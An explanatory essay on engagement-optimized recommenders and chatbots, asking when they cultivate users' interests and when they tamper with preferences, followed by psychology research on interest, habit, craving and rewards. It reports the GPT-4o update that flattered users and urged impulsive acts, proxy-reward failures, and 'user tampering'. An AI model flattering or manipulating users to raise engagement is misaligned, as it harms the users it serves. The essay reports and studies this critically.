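# Cultivating Interests versus Tampering with Preferences in Engagement-Optimized AI

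## What engagement-optimized AI is, and the question it raises

Engagement-optimized AI is software that a company trains, tunes or selects to raise engagement, meaning measured use of a product, such as clicks, watch time, messages sent and return visits. The main examples are recommender systems, which choose the posts and videos in a feed, and chatbots whose makers tune them on users' ratings and habits. Both can change what their users want, as can teachers, friends, advertisers and cults. Few people would put all of those influences in one class, and it is difficult to say where a feed or a chatbot belongs.

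In *The Value Change Problem*, a sequence of essays, AI safety researcher Nora Ammann illustrates the difficulty with three people who come to love jazz. Daniel sleeps through part of a jazz concert he attends with a friend who adores the music, but he suspects he is missing something. He spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts. He finds it hard to pay attention at first, but he ends up loving jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological techniques and psychoactive drugs to produce it in its members, and she comes to love jazz too. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender starts serving videos praising it. A few weeks later, Finley is obsessed, goes to concerts and reads books about jazz.

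Most people would say that Daniel's change is fine and Elsa's is not. Both end up loving jazz, so the outcome can't explain the difference. Finley's case is harder to judge. Finley never went looking for jazz and had no idea it might be worth the effort. The company built its recommender to make money, and broadening people's interests was at best a side effect. Feeds can also lead to compulsive watching, which makes it harder to step back and stop. But nobody drugged or coerced Finley, and the books and concerts are what one would hope to see after a few months with a good music teacher. Ammann, who treats self-determination as the mark of a legitimate change, finds signs of both legitimate and illegitimate change in the case. The story also leaves out relevant details, such as why the system recommended jazz and whether Finley would still put on a record if the videos stopped.

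### How a feed picks the next video

*Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), a guide for platforms and policymakers, describes a four-stage process for choosing what to show a user. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A pass that uses little computation then narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a set of candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate for that user at that moment, and a final pass reorders the list, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen.

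Engagement enters mainly at the ranking stage, and the social network X (2026) has published the code for that stage of its "For You" feed. A neural network reads the user's history of likes, replies, shares and so on. For each candidate post it then estimates the probability of fifteen different actions, among them liking, replying, clicking, lingering, following the author, and blocking or reporting the author. The score is a weighted sum:

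score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + … + w₁₅ × P(action₁₅)

Likes and reposts carry positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports carry negative ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 5, and no other action counts. A jazz clip with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. A political post with a 4% chance of a like and a 6% chance of a reply scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so it ranks higher, even if most of those replies would be furious.

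The system learns in two ways. First, the platform logs how people respond to the items it shows them, and training adjusts the network so that its probabilities better match the log. If people click on something the network gave a 5% chance, its estimate for similar items goes up, and if they scroll past, it goes down. Second, and more quickly, each click is added to the user's own history, which the network uses the next time it ranks items. If Finley watches one jazz video to the end, the next one can therefore score higher without any retraining. The "not interested" option is the closest Finley has to a way of telling the system whether any of it is worthwhile.

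### How a chatbot learns from ratings

Chatbot companies use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, the model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals score them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. How the model ends up behaving depends on where the scores come from.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta scored chatbot replies by how likely users were to put a heart on them. Users of the Meta AI chatbot do this for about one message in a thousand. The researchers collected a million examples, oversampling hearts to 10%, and trained a small model to predict from the last few turns of conversation whether a reply would get a heart. They then had the chatbot write four replies at a time and trained it towards the best-scoring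 one, while also training it on separate scores for helpfulness and safety. When the heart score had its heaviest weight, users in a live test gave 28% more hearts than users of the baseline model did, and the helpfulness score fell by 16%.

The chatbot also said goodbye more often. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. This happened because people often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, so farewells predict hearts. The change would not have suited a company that wanted longer conversations, which shows that engagement is not a single quantity.

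*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes fifteen generations of a social chatbot that another Meta team built for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger with the direct aim of increasing use. The team measured engagement by its breadth, the average share of periods in a test week in which a user engaged at all, and its depth, the average amount of engagement among users who engaged at least once. Most of the reward came from a model that predicted which of two replies paid annotators would judge more engaging. Models of real users' behavior, including one that predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes, helped select training examples. Seven of the eight models Meta released publicly raised engagement in week-long randomized tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

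### Policy, reward and horizon

The same three terms describe both feeds and chatbots. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action based on what it has observed. For a feed, the action might be showing a particular video after a given viewing history, and for a chatbot, giving a particular reply at a given point in a conversation.

Reward is the number that training is designed to increase. It is usually a proxy for what the company wants, and the proxy can fail. On the reward model's scoring of user traffic, the twelfth generation of Meta's social chatbot did better than any successful version, winning 70.7% of comparisons with its predecessor. But depth of engagement among real users fell by 2.9%.

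The horizon, H, is the number of steps of reward that training takes into account, starting with the present one. Training increases the expected value of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H, where r₁ is the reward for the present step, r₂ the reward for the next, and so on. With H = 1, only the user's response to the current video or reply counts. With a large H, training can favor a video that gets a lukewarm response today if it leads the user to watch more next month, which may create an incentive to change users.

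In practice, a system can have more than one horizon. Nie and colleagues trained on fixed fragments of conversation and optimized only the final reply, the shortest possible horizon. But Meta then used week-long tests to decide which model to ship, so a model's effects on users during that week could affect the choice. OpenAI ran into trouble with a short horizon. In April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

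### Engagement, preference, interest and welfare

Watch-time logs record engagement, but product teams, critics and users tend to treat them as evidence of what people prefer, what interests them, or what is good for them.

A preference is a disposition to choose or value one thing over another. Economists infer preferences from choices, and survey researchers ask about them. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) point out that both methods go wrong, because people misreport what they want and don't always choose it. They cite a formal result by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that no observer can recover both a person's preferences and how rationally the person pursues them from behavior alone, without some normative assumption. For example, someone who watches six hours of jazz clips could be a devoted listener with excellent self-control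 or a mildly curious one with none.

Psychologists use "interest" to mean more than liking. Renninger, in *Interest and Motivation in Informal Science Learning*, describes it as feelings for a particular subject together with stored knowledge of it, stored value for it, and a readiness to return to it. Something in the surroundings can trigger a situational interest, which may fade when that thing is gone, whereas an individual interest lasts and leads the person to return unprompted.

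Welfare is how well a person's life goes. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, and platforms need something they can estimate, so Moehring and colleagues use "long-term user value" instead, meaning outcomes that match the user's considered, forward-looking preferences rather than momentary impulses.

Any of the four can diverge from any of the others. An audit of Twitter (now X) by Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, shows engagement diverging from preference. They recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets from each user's engagement-ranked feed and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. The ranked feed's tweets were angrier (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostile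 towards political opponents (by 0.24), and users did not prefer the political tweets it had picked. Yet earlier experiments at Twitter had found that the ranked feed kept people on the site for longer. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) lists some ways engagement can diverge from preference: people reply because they are angry, click to find out what something is, and watch addictive videos out of temptation.

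Renninger illustrates the difference between engagement and interest with two 17-year-olds, composites of real students, at XLAB, a laboratory for school pupils in Göttingen. One is there because a biology teacher signed up the whole class, and will probably not return unless the visit sparks an interest. The other loves physics and comes often. If the laser broke, or if a good online discussion about building CD players took place at the same time, the second student might stop coming but still care about physics as much as ever, so attendance would be a misleading measure of interest for both students.

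People may use a platform even when its existence makes them worse off. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who had incentives to answer truthfully. On the standard measure, which takes everyone else's use as given, the platforms made the students better off. The result became negative when the economists counted the harm that a platform's popularity does to people who stay off it. Some active users would have preferred that the platform not exist. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) describes earlier research in which users rarely regretted messaging and posting but often regretted scrolling through a feed, typically after opening the app for a good reason and getting sidetracked. But engagement and welfare are not opposites. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel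 behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings left consumers substantially better off than a bestseller list did, though the benefits were uneven.

The GPT-4o update separates preference from welfare, or at least shows how they could separate. The people who tried the new model in OpenAI's small-scale tests seemed to like it, and OpenAI launched it largely for that reason, over the unease of some of its expert testers. The same model validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. (OpenAI reported a risk to users here; it did not measure any harm.)

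Imagined cases are enough to illustrate the last two pairs. Someone may have a stable preference for jazz over pop at every dinner party without ever wondering who is playing. Someone else may study racing form for twenty years, know and love the subject, and still lose their house by betting.

### Cultivator or tamperer

Two systems could each take a user like Finley from ten minutes of jazz a week to three hours and produce identical engagement logs. What facts about the systems, the user and how the change came about would mean that one system cultivated the user's interests and the other tampered with the user's preferences?

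A cultivator helps a passing attraction grow into an individual interest. A tamperer shifts a user's preferences because the changed user yields more reward; recommender researchers call this "user tampering". The same system can do both, because the first definition concerns what has grown in the user and the second concerns why the system produced the change. If jazz lovers watch more video than other people, a recommender with a long enough horizon might turn Finley into a genuine jazz lover for that reason. It isn't obvious whether anyone should object if Finley gains an interest and the company gains watch time.

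The log mostly lacks the facts that bear on the question, and more of the usual data doesn't supply them. These facts include whether Finley goes back to jazz when the feed stops offering it, and whether Finley can now hear things in the music that were inaudible before. They also include what Finley would have come to like with a different recommender or none, and whether the system would have shown the same clips if its reward had not depended on how Finley changed. We also don't know whether Finley would approve, knowing all this and with time to think it over. Moehring and colleagues sort signals by how clearly they indicate what a user wants, and they put long-term retention among the clear ones, but a person who can no longer put the phone down also stays for years.

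Forbidding such systems to change anyone's preferences would also rule out good changes. Judging by the first concert, Daniel disliked jazz, and a system that kept his tastes as it found them would have steered him away from it for good. Ammann's sequence covers two failures: causing illegitimate change in people's values, and preventing legitimate change. Her example of the second is George, who asks an AI assistant for a new hobby and gets suggestions fitted to the values he is presumed to hold already. *The Four-Phase Model Of Interest Development* (Hidi and Renninger, 2026) holds that interest is malleable and that other people and the design of the surroundings help to trigger it, so a feed that only repeats a user's history withholds some of what new interests grow from. Another month of the same music would also influence the user.

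## How a passing interest becomes a lasting one

Most research on how interests grow starts from the four-phase model that two educational psychologists, Hidi and Renninger, published in 2006. "Interest" has two meanings in the model: the state of mind of someone absorbed in a subject, and the motivation to return to it later. A new interest begins when something triggers the state. With enough opportunity and support, it can develop from a triggered situational interest into a maintained situational interest, an emerging individual interest and finally a well-developed individual interest. In *Triggering and maintaining interest in early phases of interest development* (2019), Renninger, Bachrach and Hidi explain that they call these phases rather than stages because an interest can stagnate, fall off or disappear along the way.

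### From a pig's heart to physiology

In Renninger's example, a reluctant 17-year-old visits XLAB because a biology teacher signed up the whole class. The day's task, dissecting a pig's heart, disgusts the student. Disgust can be enough for a triggered situational interest, because the feeling needn't be pleasant as long as it grabs attention. Wearing a lab coat, having a partner the student can identify with, or remembering a relative's heart attack may also help. The student knows almost nothing about hearts and hasn't decided whether biology is worth the trouble, so nearly all the support has to come from outside, including from staff who point out what to look at. The interest is also easy to lose, and it probably ends there if the partner vows never to come back or something more appealing is on next week.

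Suppose the student returns to work on a lung and keeps coming for a month. This is a maintained situational interest, in which attention lasts through a long session or lapses and comes back. The student now enjoys the work, has learned some anatomy, and finds it meaningful because of the relative's illness. But the interest still depends on the setting, and the student may not yet be able to tell liking biology from liking the people in the lab. Projects, group work and one-to-one tutoring can all sustain it. In a summer biology workshop that Renninger and colleagues studied, interest tended to lapse when children got little individual attention, had partners of very different ability, found the ideas too hard or ran out of time.

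Renninger's story ends with a possible second visit, but the student might later wonder how a transplanted heart can beat when the surgeon has cut its nerves, and look it up without being asked. This would be an emerging individual interest. The student now has a store of knowledge and a sense that the subject matters, along with good feelings about it, and sustains the interest mostly on their own. Other people still help, for instance by answering the next question or suggesting a harder book. Without such opportunities, the interest may fade or another may replace it. In King's *Exploring interest in education* (2024), Hidi gives the example of a child who moves on from dinosaurs to chess.

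A few years later the student has a well-developed individual interest in physiology, knows more about it and values it more than most other pursuits, and would give up an evening at the movies for it. A failed experiment is annoying but doesn't end the interest. The student mostly needs challenge and good information from others. Renninger expects that condescending staff, or a lab that leaves visitors nothing to decide, would put such a student off XLAB but not off physiology. A long period with no chance to pursue the subject is a bigger threat to the interest.

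### Feeling first, knowledge and value later

Feelings matter in all four phases, but they account for most of the interest in the early ones. Hidi tells King that at the very beginning, a person may neither know anything about the subject nor value it. As they learn about it, they find questions to ask. Pursuing the answers gives them more reasons to value the subject, and their interest comes to depend less on new surprises.

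If this is right, a system can be very good at triggering interest and bad at developing it. Renninger and colleagues cite work by Magner and colleagues (2014) in which decorative illustrations in learning materials triggered situational interest but didn't maintain it, and disrupted learning for people whose interest was less developed.

The evidence for the order of events is mixed. Linnenbrink-Garcia, Patall and Messersmith (2013) split situational interest into three parts, which are the initial trigger, the feelings that maintain it and the value that does so. They report earlier studies in which these parts were distinct from one another and from individual interest, and predicted how individual interest changed during the school year.

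In *The Multidimensional Structure of Interest*, Draijer, Bakker and colleagues (2020) studied a much wider range of interests by having 94 Dutch pupils aged 13 to 16 log theirs in a phone app for two weeks. The pupils rated each of their interests, 1,247 in total, from 0 to 100 on six scales: how long they had had it, how much they valued it, how far they drove it themselves, how often they pursued it, how intensely they pursued it, and how well they had mastered it. For 86% of the interests, the six ratings were roughly level, whether high, middling or low, as one would expect if interests build up on every dimension together.

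The remaining 14% fell into two odd patterns. In one, pupils placed a high value on something new that they had not mastered, such as the terrorist attacks in Paris, which had happened just before the study. People can evidently value a subject early on when it relates to something they already care about. In the other pattern, pupils had held an interest for a long time but rated it low for value, intensity and mastery. Watching television made up 30% of that group. A pastime can therefore last for years without acquiring the other features of an individual interest, so users' loyalty to a platform doesn't necessarily mean they have developed one. The study relied on self-reports and measured each interest only once, so it can't show how interests develop. The number of patterns was also partly a judgment call, since adding more kept improving the statistical fit.

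Learning more about a topic can also reduce interest in it. In *Development of interest and role of choice during sequential knowledge acquisition*, Fastrich and Murayama (2020) gave people facts about little-known countries, such as Chad and Andorra, one category at a time. Participants rated their interest in the country after each category. Their interest rose at first, leveled off and then declined. When participants could choose which category to read next, their interest grew more and began to decline later. People tended to stop reading about a country once their interest in it started to fall.

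These experiments deliberately covered only the early development of interest, and they measured exposure to facts rather than understanding. Perhaps the facts stopped being surprising before they had raised many questions. Still, the results suggest that a steady supply of information about a subject is not enough to produce a lasting interest in it.

### Why a trigger works on one person and not another

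In their 2026 paper on individual differences, Hidi and Renninger argue that interest is universal and has a physiological basis, so any typically functioning person can develop an interest. Its triggers vary with genetics, personal characteristics, other people and the surroundings. They describe interest as following a linear path over the long run, with normal fluctuations. On this view, a quiet month or an excited week is poor evidence of whether an interest will last.

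Renninger and colleagues analyzed field notes on eight children aged 9 to 12 who attended the summer workshop for an hour a day, four days a week, for five weeks. None of the children had more than a triggered interest in science. The researchers looked for eleven potential triggers, including novelty, challenge, group work and hands-on activity, and found between three and nine of them in a typical session. They never found one operating alone, and the same trigger could hold one child's interest and lose another's. The success of group work always depended on the children's sociability, and the success of autonomy always depended on their independence and openness.

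These patterns come from eight children with no comparison group, so they are best treated as hypotheses. But they count against the idea that a designer can find the feature that is most interesting on average and give it to everybody. Pressick-Kilborn, writing about interest in classrooms, quotes a similar point from an earlier paper by Renninger and Su, that supports and intended triggers guarantee nothing and that interest seems to develop when a task leads learners to find meaning for themselves.

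### Following interest over time

Nearly every paper on interest cites the four-phase model, but few researchers have tested it as a whole. Rotgans and Schmidt (2017) made this complaint in *Interest Development*, describing the model's empirical support as limited. They also thought Hidi and Renninger had said too little about the mechanism that triggers interest, what "maintaining" it consists of, and how long each phase lasts. In their view, situational interest is a need for knowledge that learning satisfies, so teachers can't maintain the interest and have to arouse it again with something new.

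Their first study followed 187 ten-year-olds in five classes at a school in Singapore. The children spent two hours a week for four weeks on the properties of light, and each week began with a problem. In one, friends about to enter a cave argue over whether they need a torch or their eyes will adjust to the dark. The children wrote down what they knew and what they needed to find out, then studied on their own. At the start of each week, they rated their individual interest in science, including how much they read about it outside school. They also rated their situational interest in the topic immediately before and after seeing the problem, and the difference between the two ratings was that week's "arousal".

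Rotgans and Schmidt then used growth-curve analysis, which in effect fits a line to each child's four ratings of individual interest:

individual interest = starting level + slope × t, where t = 0, 1, 2, 3 for the four weeks

Children's individual interest rose by an average of 0.09 points a week on a five-point scale, and it rose faster in children with higher average arousal of situational interest (a coefficient of 0.10, p = 0.02). Rotgans and Schmidt took this as support for the model, in which repeatedly triggering situational interest makes individual interest grow.

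One reason for caution is that every child got the problems, so there was no comparison group. The children also rated their individual interest before each week's problem, so the fourth problem came after the final rating and can't have caused any of the growth, yet it supplied a quarter of the arousal score. The paper is also inconsistent. The text gives arousal a positive coefficient (0.25) for the starting level of individual interest, but the simple correlations between the two are negative in all four weeks, from −0.20 in the first to −0.11 in the last. If the correlations are right, the problems excited the less interested children most, and those children then caught up a little. The problems may have made reluctant children more interested, or the change may be regression to the mean, the tendency of people with low scores to score closer to average the next time.

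In the second study, which had a control group, Rotgans and Schmidt randomly assigned two of four classes (129 children in all) to get the problems. In the other two, the teacher gave the same information as a plain statement ("you will find out why you need a light source"). Individual interest rose by 0.03 points a week in the problem classes and fell by 0.03 in the others. That is a gap of 0.18 points between the first and last ratings, again on a five-point scale. Arousal also predicted growth among the children who got the problems (coefficient 0.18, p < 0.001).

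With only two classes in each group, anything peculiar to one class could have affected the result, and the problem classes started out more interested in science (3.39 against 3.05). Children in the problem classes also set their own learning goals, while the others got theirs from the teacher. Rotgans and Schmidt reply that the children reported their situational interest before setting any goals, so the goals can't explain why that interest was aroused. They concede that goal-setting may have raised individual interest directly.

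The two studies are decent evidence that a month of good problems can slightly increase children's interest in a school subject. They are much weaker evidence for four distinct phases, and Rotgans and Schmidt doubt that it is useful to distinguish so many. They also didn't check whether the gains lasted after the problems stopped, which matters most for telling a lasting interest from a passing one. On individual questions, children reported reading more about science outside school, but no greater wish for a career in science.

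An earlier study by Harackiewicz and colleagues (2008) used a more convincing outcome, the choices students made after the original lectures had ended rather than their answers on a questionnaire. As Rotgans and Schmidt describe it, students' situational interest at the start of an introductory psychology course predicted their interest during it, which in turn was associated with taking more psychology courses and majoring in the subject. But the study was correlational, and people already drawn to psychology may both enjoy the first course and sign up for more. Rotgans and Schmidt also read the earlier work behind Linnenbrink-Garcia's three-part account less favorably than she and her colleagues do. In their reading, interest at the start of a course predicted individual interest at the end, but maintained situational interest had no significant relationship with it, so the link between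 the second and third phases is weakly supported.

### What helps an interest grow, and what hinders it

Experiments on single influences are easier to interpret than tests of the whole model. One influence is whether people see a use for what they are learning. In *Promoting Interest and Performance in High School Science Classes* (2009), Hulleman and Harackiewicz randomly assigned 262 students either to write about how their science lessons related to their own lives or to write summaries of the material. Writing about relevance raised both interest in science and grades among students who expected to do badly, but had no clear benefit for students who expected to do well.

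In a larger experiment with 1,040 introductory biology students (Harackiewicz et al., 2016), writing about the personal relevance of the material raised grades by about half a grade point among students from underrepresented minorities whose parents had not completed college. This supports the method mainly as a way of improving performance, since a student can get a better grade without gaining a lasting interest in biology.

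It also matters who comes up with the use. In *Teach It, Don't Preach It* (2015), Canning and Harackiewicz taught people a mental arithmetic technique in the laboratory. Telling them directly that it was useful lowered both interest and performance among those who lacked confidence, while having them write about its uses for themselves helped. In a second experiment, the harm from being told shrank when people could add examples of their own. A chatbot that lectures a hesitant user on the value of statistics might therefore do worse than one that asks where the user has run into a misleading graph. (Rewards can backfire too, by weakening an interest people already have.)

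People's beliefs about where interests come from also affect how those interests develop. *Implicit Theories of Interest* (O'Keefe, Dweck and Walton, 2018) compared people who think interests already exist and have to be found with people who think interests are developed. Across five studies, those who believed interests are found were less drawn to subjects outside their existing ones and more likely to expect a true passion to supply endless motivation. In the last study, the researchers first induced one belief or the other, then had participants watch an engaging video about black holes and read a difficult scientific article on the same subject. Interest dropped after the article, and it dropped further among people who had been led to believe that interests are found.

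O'Keefe and colleagues (2023) later tested the idea outside the laboratory and reported that teaching liberal arts undergraduates that interests develop over time increased their interest in math and science coursework. The same researcher led both projects, so the second extends the first but does not independently replicate it. The black-hole study also covered only about an hour, whereas an individual interest may take years to develop. Beliefs about interest can also affect teachers. Renninger warns that museum and laboratory staff who think visitors either have an interest or lack one may conclude that there is little they can do.

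### The marks of a developing interest

Nobody can observe an interest directly, but the research suggests that an observer or auditor could look at whether a person returns to the subject unprompted, asks their own questions, learns more about it, persists when it gets difficult, and relies less on outside triggers. The evidence is stronger for some of these signs than for others.

Unprompted return is the best-supported sign of a lasting interest. Renninger and colleagues use it to judge which phase of interest a learner is in, along with how often and how deeply the learner engages with the subject compared with other activities, and whether they can do so independently. A tendency to return is part of the definition of individual interest, so finding it in interested people proves little. The psychology study offers better evidence, because it links students' earlier situational interest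 to the courses they later chose. Duration alone is a poor substitute, as the Dutch pupils' television-watching suggests.

Most of the evidence on people's own questions comes from case studies and field notes. Renninger describes a boy called Will, in a gardening project for inner-city youths, who asks what flies are good for. The gardener says they help break down old plant material. Will asks what flies eat, hears about maggots in compost piles, and wants to know whether the group is going to make compost. In the biology workshop, a girl who doubted that every seed had a baby plant inside decided to soak more kinds and open them the next day. These examples don't establish that children who ask such questions are still interested years later, and a talkative child may just ask more of them. In the model, people in the later phases also look for the answers themselves, which is probably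 better evidence of lasting interest than asking.

Knowledge clearly grows with interest. In the study by Draijer and colleagues, mastery rose and fell with the other ratings for most interests. It is less clear which causes the other, though Rotgans and Schmidt cite their own further studies as evidence that individual interest is a by-product of learning rather than a cause of it. The knowledge also has to be about the subject of the interest. Renninger describes amateur birdwatchers who collected data for scientists at Cornell and learned more about the biology and habitats of cavity-nesting birds. Their attitudes towards science and their understanding of its concepts showed no gains, so a general science test would have missed what they had learned.

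There is reasonable evidence that persistence accompanies interest. Renninger and Hidi (2019), in *To Level the Playing Field, Develop Interest*, argue that developing an interest helps people persist and work with negative feedback. The birdwatchers revised their instructions for collecting data when the instructions didn't work. But people also persist for grades or money, and the black-hole experiment shows that what people believe about interests can affect how much interest they keep after reading a hard article. Giving up may therefore reflect a person's beliefs about how a passion should feel.

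A declining need for outside triggers is central to the model, but it has been tested directly the least. Rotgans and Schmidt found that interest grew only in classes that were given a new problem every week, and they didn't follow the children after the problems ended. The Dutch pupils said they drove their stronger interests themselves, but these data again come from a single point in time. Renninger describes even well-developed interests as only "typically" self-generated, so the sign to look for is a falling share of prompted activity rather than complete independence. Someone who has loved biology for twenty years may still go to a lecture because a friend sent a link.

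## How interest differs from habit, craving and obsession

People can return to something unprompted for reasons other than interest. Suppose Finley, who discovered jazz through the recommender, now opens the video app at eleven every night without any notification. An individual interest in jazz would explain that, but so would a habit of reaching for the phone in bed, a craving that persists after the videos have stopped being enjoyable, or an obsession that Finley enjoys but can't set aside. These states can also coexist. A pianist who sits down to practice after breakfast without thinking about it has a habit that serves an interest.

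### Acting on a cue

A habit is a learned link between a setting and an action. People form one by repeating a rewarding action in the same setting until the setting alone brings the action to mind. According to Wood and Rünger (2016) in *Psychology of Habit*, the two defining features of habits are that recurring cues trigger them and that short-term changes in a person's goals barely affect them, even when the action no longer brings anything the person wants.

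Neal and colleagues (2011) ran a study in a local cinema. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the movies ate more of it than people with a weak habit, even when it was stale and they disliked it. In a campus meeting room, where the researchers showed music videos instead, people with the same strong habit ate little of the stale popcorn. Without the cinema to prompt the habit, they ate according to taste.

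Someone with an interest in jazz would notice if the recordings got worse, and would look for better ones elsewhere. If Finley's nightly session is only a habit, dull videos won't end it, but charging the phone in the kitchen might.

Laboratory tests of habit work like the stale popcorn experiment. Researchers train people to choose a snack when they see a certain picture, let them eat that snack until they want no more, and check whether they still choose it. For everyday habits, researchers usually ask how often people do something and whether they do it in the same setting, or how automatic it feels. Wood and Rünger think reaction times may be more valid, because they show how quickly a cue brings the action to mind. None of these methods measures whether the person cares about the subject. Asking directly has its own problem, because people tend to infer from how often they do something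 that they meant to do it. Heavy users who say they are really into something may partly be inferring that from their heavy use.

In animals, habits develop most readily when a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, so that responding faster doesn't bring more of it. Checking a phone for new messages is similar, though this is only an analogy. Planning and deliberate choice hinder habit formation, so a feed that picks the next video itself would probably form habits more easily than a catalog that users choose from.

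### Wanting without liking

Craving is a felt pull towards something, and it can occur without pleasure, just as pleasure can occur without craving. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues showed this with rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do. When the researchers destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the rats' brains, the animals stopped seeking food and would have starved without tube feeding, but they still licked their lips when sugar reached their tongues. Berridge and Valenstein (1991) found the reverse when they used electrical stimulation to make rats eat more, which did not increase the animals' signs of enjoying the food.

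Berridge calls the pull "wanting" and the pleasure "liking". He uses quotation marks because this kind of wanting can conflict with what a person wants on reflection. In the theory of addiction that he and Terry Robinson published in 1993, repeated drug use makes the brain's wanting system overreact to anything associated with the drug. The craving can then grow while the pleasure stays the same or shrinks, and the craving can return years after the person has quit.

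A habit needs no feeling of desire, and someone who is kept from carrying it out may hardly notice. Someone with a craving notices when it goes unmet and will go to some trouble to satisfy it. A lasting interest also pulls people back, but they still enjoy what they return to. To detect a craving, researchers can ask people to rate separately how much they want something and how much they like it. Ihssen and Wadsley (2021) did this for social networking sites and found that wanting predicted how often people checked them and how problematic their use was, while liking did not. These findings fit Berridge's account, but they are correlations between self-reports, and the strongest evidence for that account still comes from animals and drugs.

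Craving is only one symptom of addiction. Nature Asia's *Psychology* (2025) also lists difficulty controlling use, withdrawal, and continued use despite harm. It describes research on 1,204 American adults by Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood, who concluded that most excessive social media use comes from habit rather than addiction. Anderson says in Caltech Magazine's *#SoCaltech* that nearly 20% of participants felt addicted to Instagram, but under 2.5% met a clinical scale's criteria for being at risk of addiction.

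### Harmonious and obsessive passion

Obsession is harder to separate from interest, because an obsessed person may love the subject and know a lot about it. The psychologist Robert Vallerand and his colleagues (2003) define a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that someone likes, finds important, and puts time and energy into. By this definition, many well-developed individual interests are passions.

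Vallerand distinguishes two kinds of passion by how the activity became part of the person's identity. In harmonious passion, the person took up the activity freely, and it fits with the rest of their life. In obsessive passion, some pressure came with the activity, such as a need for acceptance or self-esteem, and the person feels they have to do it. His Passion Scale measures each kind with separate statements, rated from 1 to 7. One harmonious item is about whether the activity fits with the person's other activities, and one obsessive item is about difficulty controlling the urge to do it. Each person gets both scores, and some people score high on both.

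One of the 2003 studies followed cyclists in Quebec, where winter roads are icy and dangerous. Those who kept riding through the winter had earlier scored higher on obsessive passion than those who stopped. Persistence despite difficulty, which usually accompanies interest, can therefore also be a sign that someone cannot stop.

Curran and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 94 studies of passion. People with more harmonious passion reported more positive feelings and more flow (complete absorption in an activity), and they performed better. Obsessive passion went with more vitality, but also with more negative feelings and rumination. The studies were mostly correlational, so unhappiness may partly cause obsessive passion, with unhappy people clinging to the one thing that makes them feel competent. Still, a test of what Finley knows about jazz could not rule out obsession. That would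 also require asking what Finley has given up for jazz and how an evening without it feels.

### When a reward takes over

A company can also weaken an existing interest by rewarding people for pursuing it. In 1973, Lepper, Greene and Nisbett watched children at a nursery school and picked out 51 who liked drawing with felt-tip pens. They promised some a "Good Player" certificate for drawing. Others got the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and a third group got nothing. One to two weeks later, the teachers put the pens out again during free play, with no certificates on offer. Children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their time with the pens, compared with 17% for those who had received nothing and 18% for those who had been surprised.

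Children who received the certificate as a surprise didn't lose interest, so the certificate itself can't have been the problem. Lepper and his colleagues suggested that people infer their motives partly from their circumstances, so a child who draws to get a certificate concludes that drawing is something one does for certificates. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan propose instead that a reward reduces interest when people feel it is controlling them, while praise can increase interest by making them feel they are good at something.

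Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) pooled 128 experiments. Their main measure was how much people chose to do an activity once the reward was no longer available. Rewards for merely doing the activity reduced this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing a task by 0.36, and rewards for doing it well by 0.28. Positive feedback raised it by 0.33. Effects on stated interest tended to be smaller. For example, rewards for merely doing the activity lowered it by 0.15.

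Judy Cameron and David Pierce had reached a milder conclusion in a 1994 meta-analysis, finding that the harm was limited and easy to avoid. Deci and his colleagues objected that the analysis had mixed in boring tasks, where people had no interest to undermine. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001) then analyzed interesting and boring tasks separately. They found that rewards made people more willing to do the boring tasks later, but did harm on interesting tasks when the reward was tangible, promised in advance and only loosely tied to how well people did. They still denied that rewards are harmful in general, and the two camps never agreed on how to group the studies. But both agree that rewards do harm in the nursery school case, in which someone promises a child a prize for doing what the child already likes.

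Many apps award points for using them and count consecutive days of use as a streak. The user knows about the reward in advance and gets it mainly for turning up, and both camps found harm under these conditions. Points and streaks are not tangible, but a paper certificate isn't worth much either. Mekler and colleagues (2017) tested points, levels and leaderboards in an online experiment where people wrote tags for pictures. People wrote more tags with these features, but there was no measurable effect on how much they enjoyed the task. One short session can't show what a 300-day streak does. The evidence on boring tasks suggests that points could help someone through the first dull weeks of Spanish. The danger seems greater later, once the learner likes the language.

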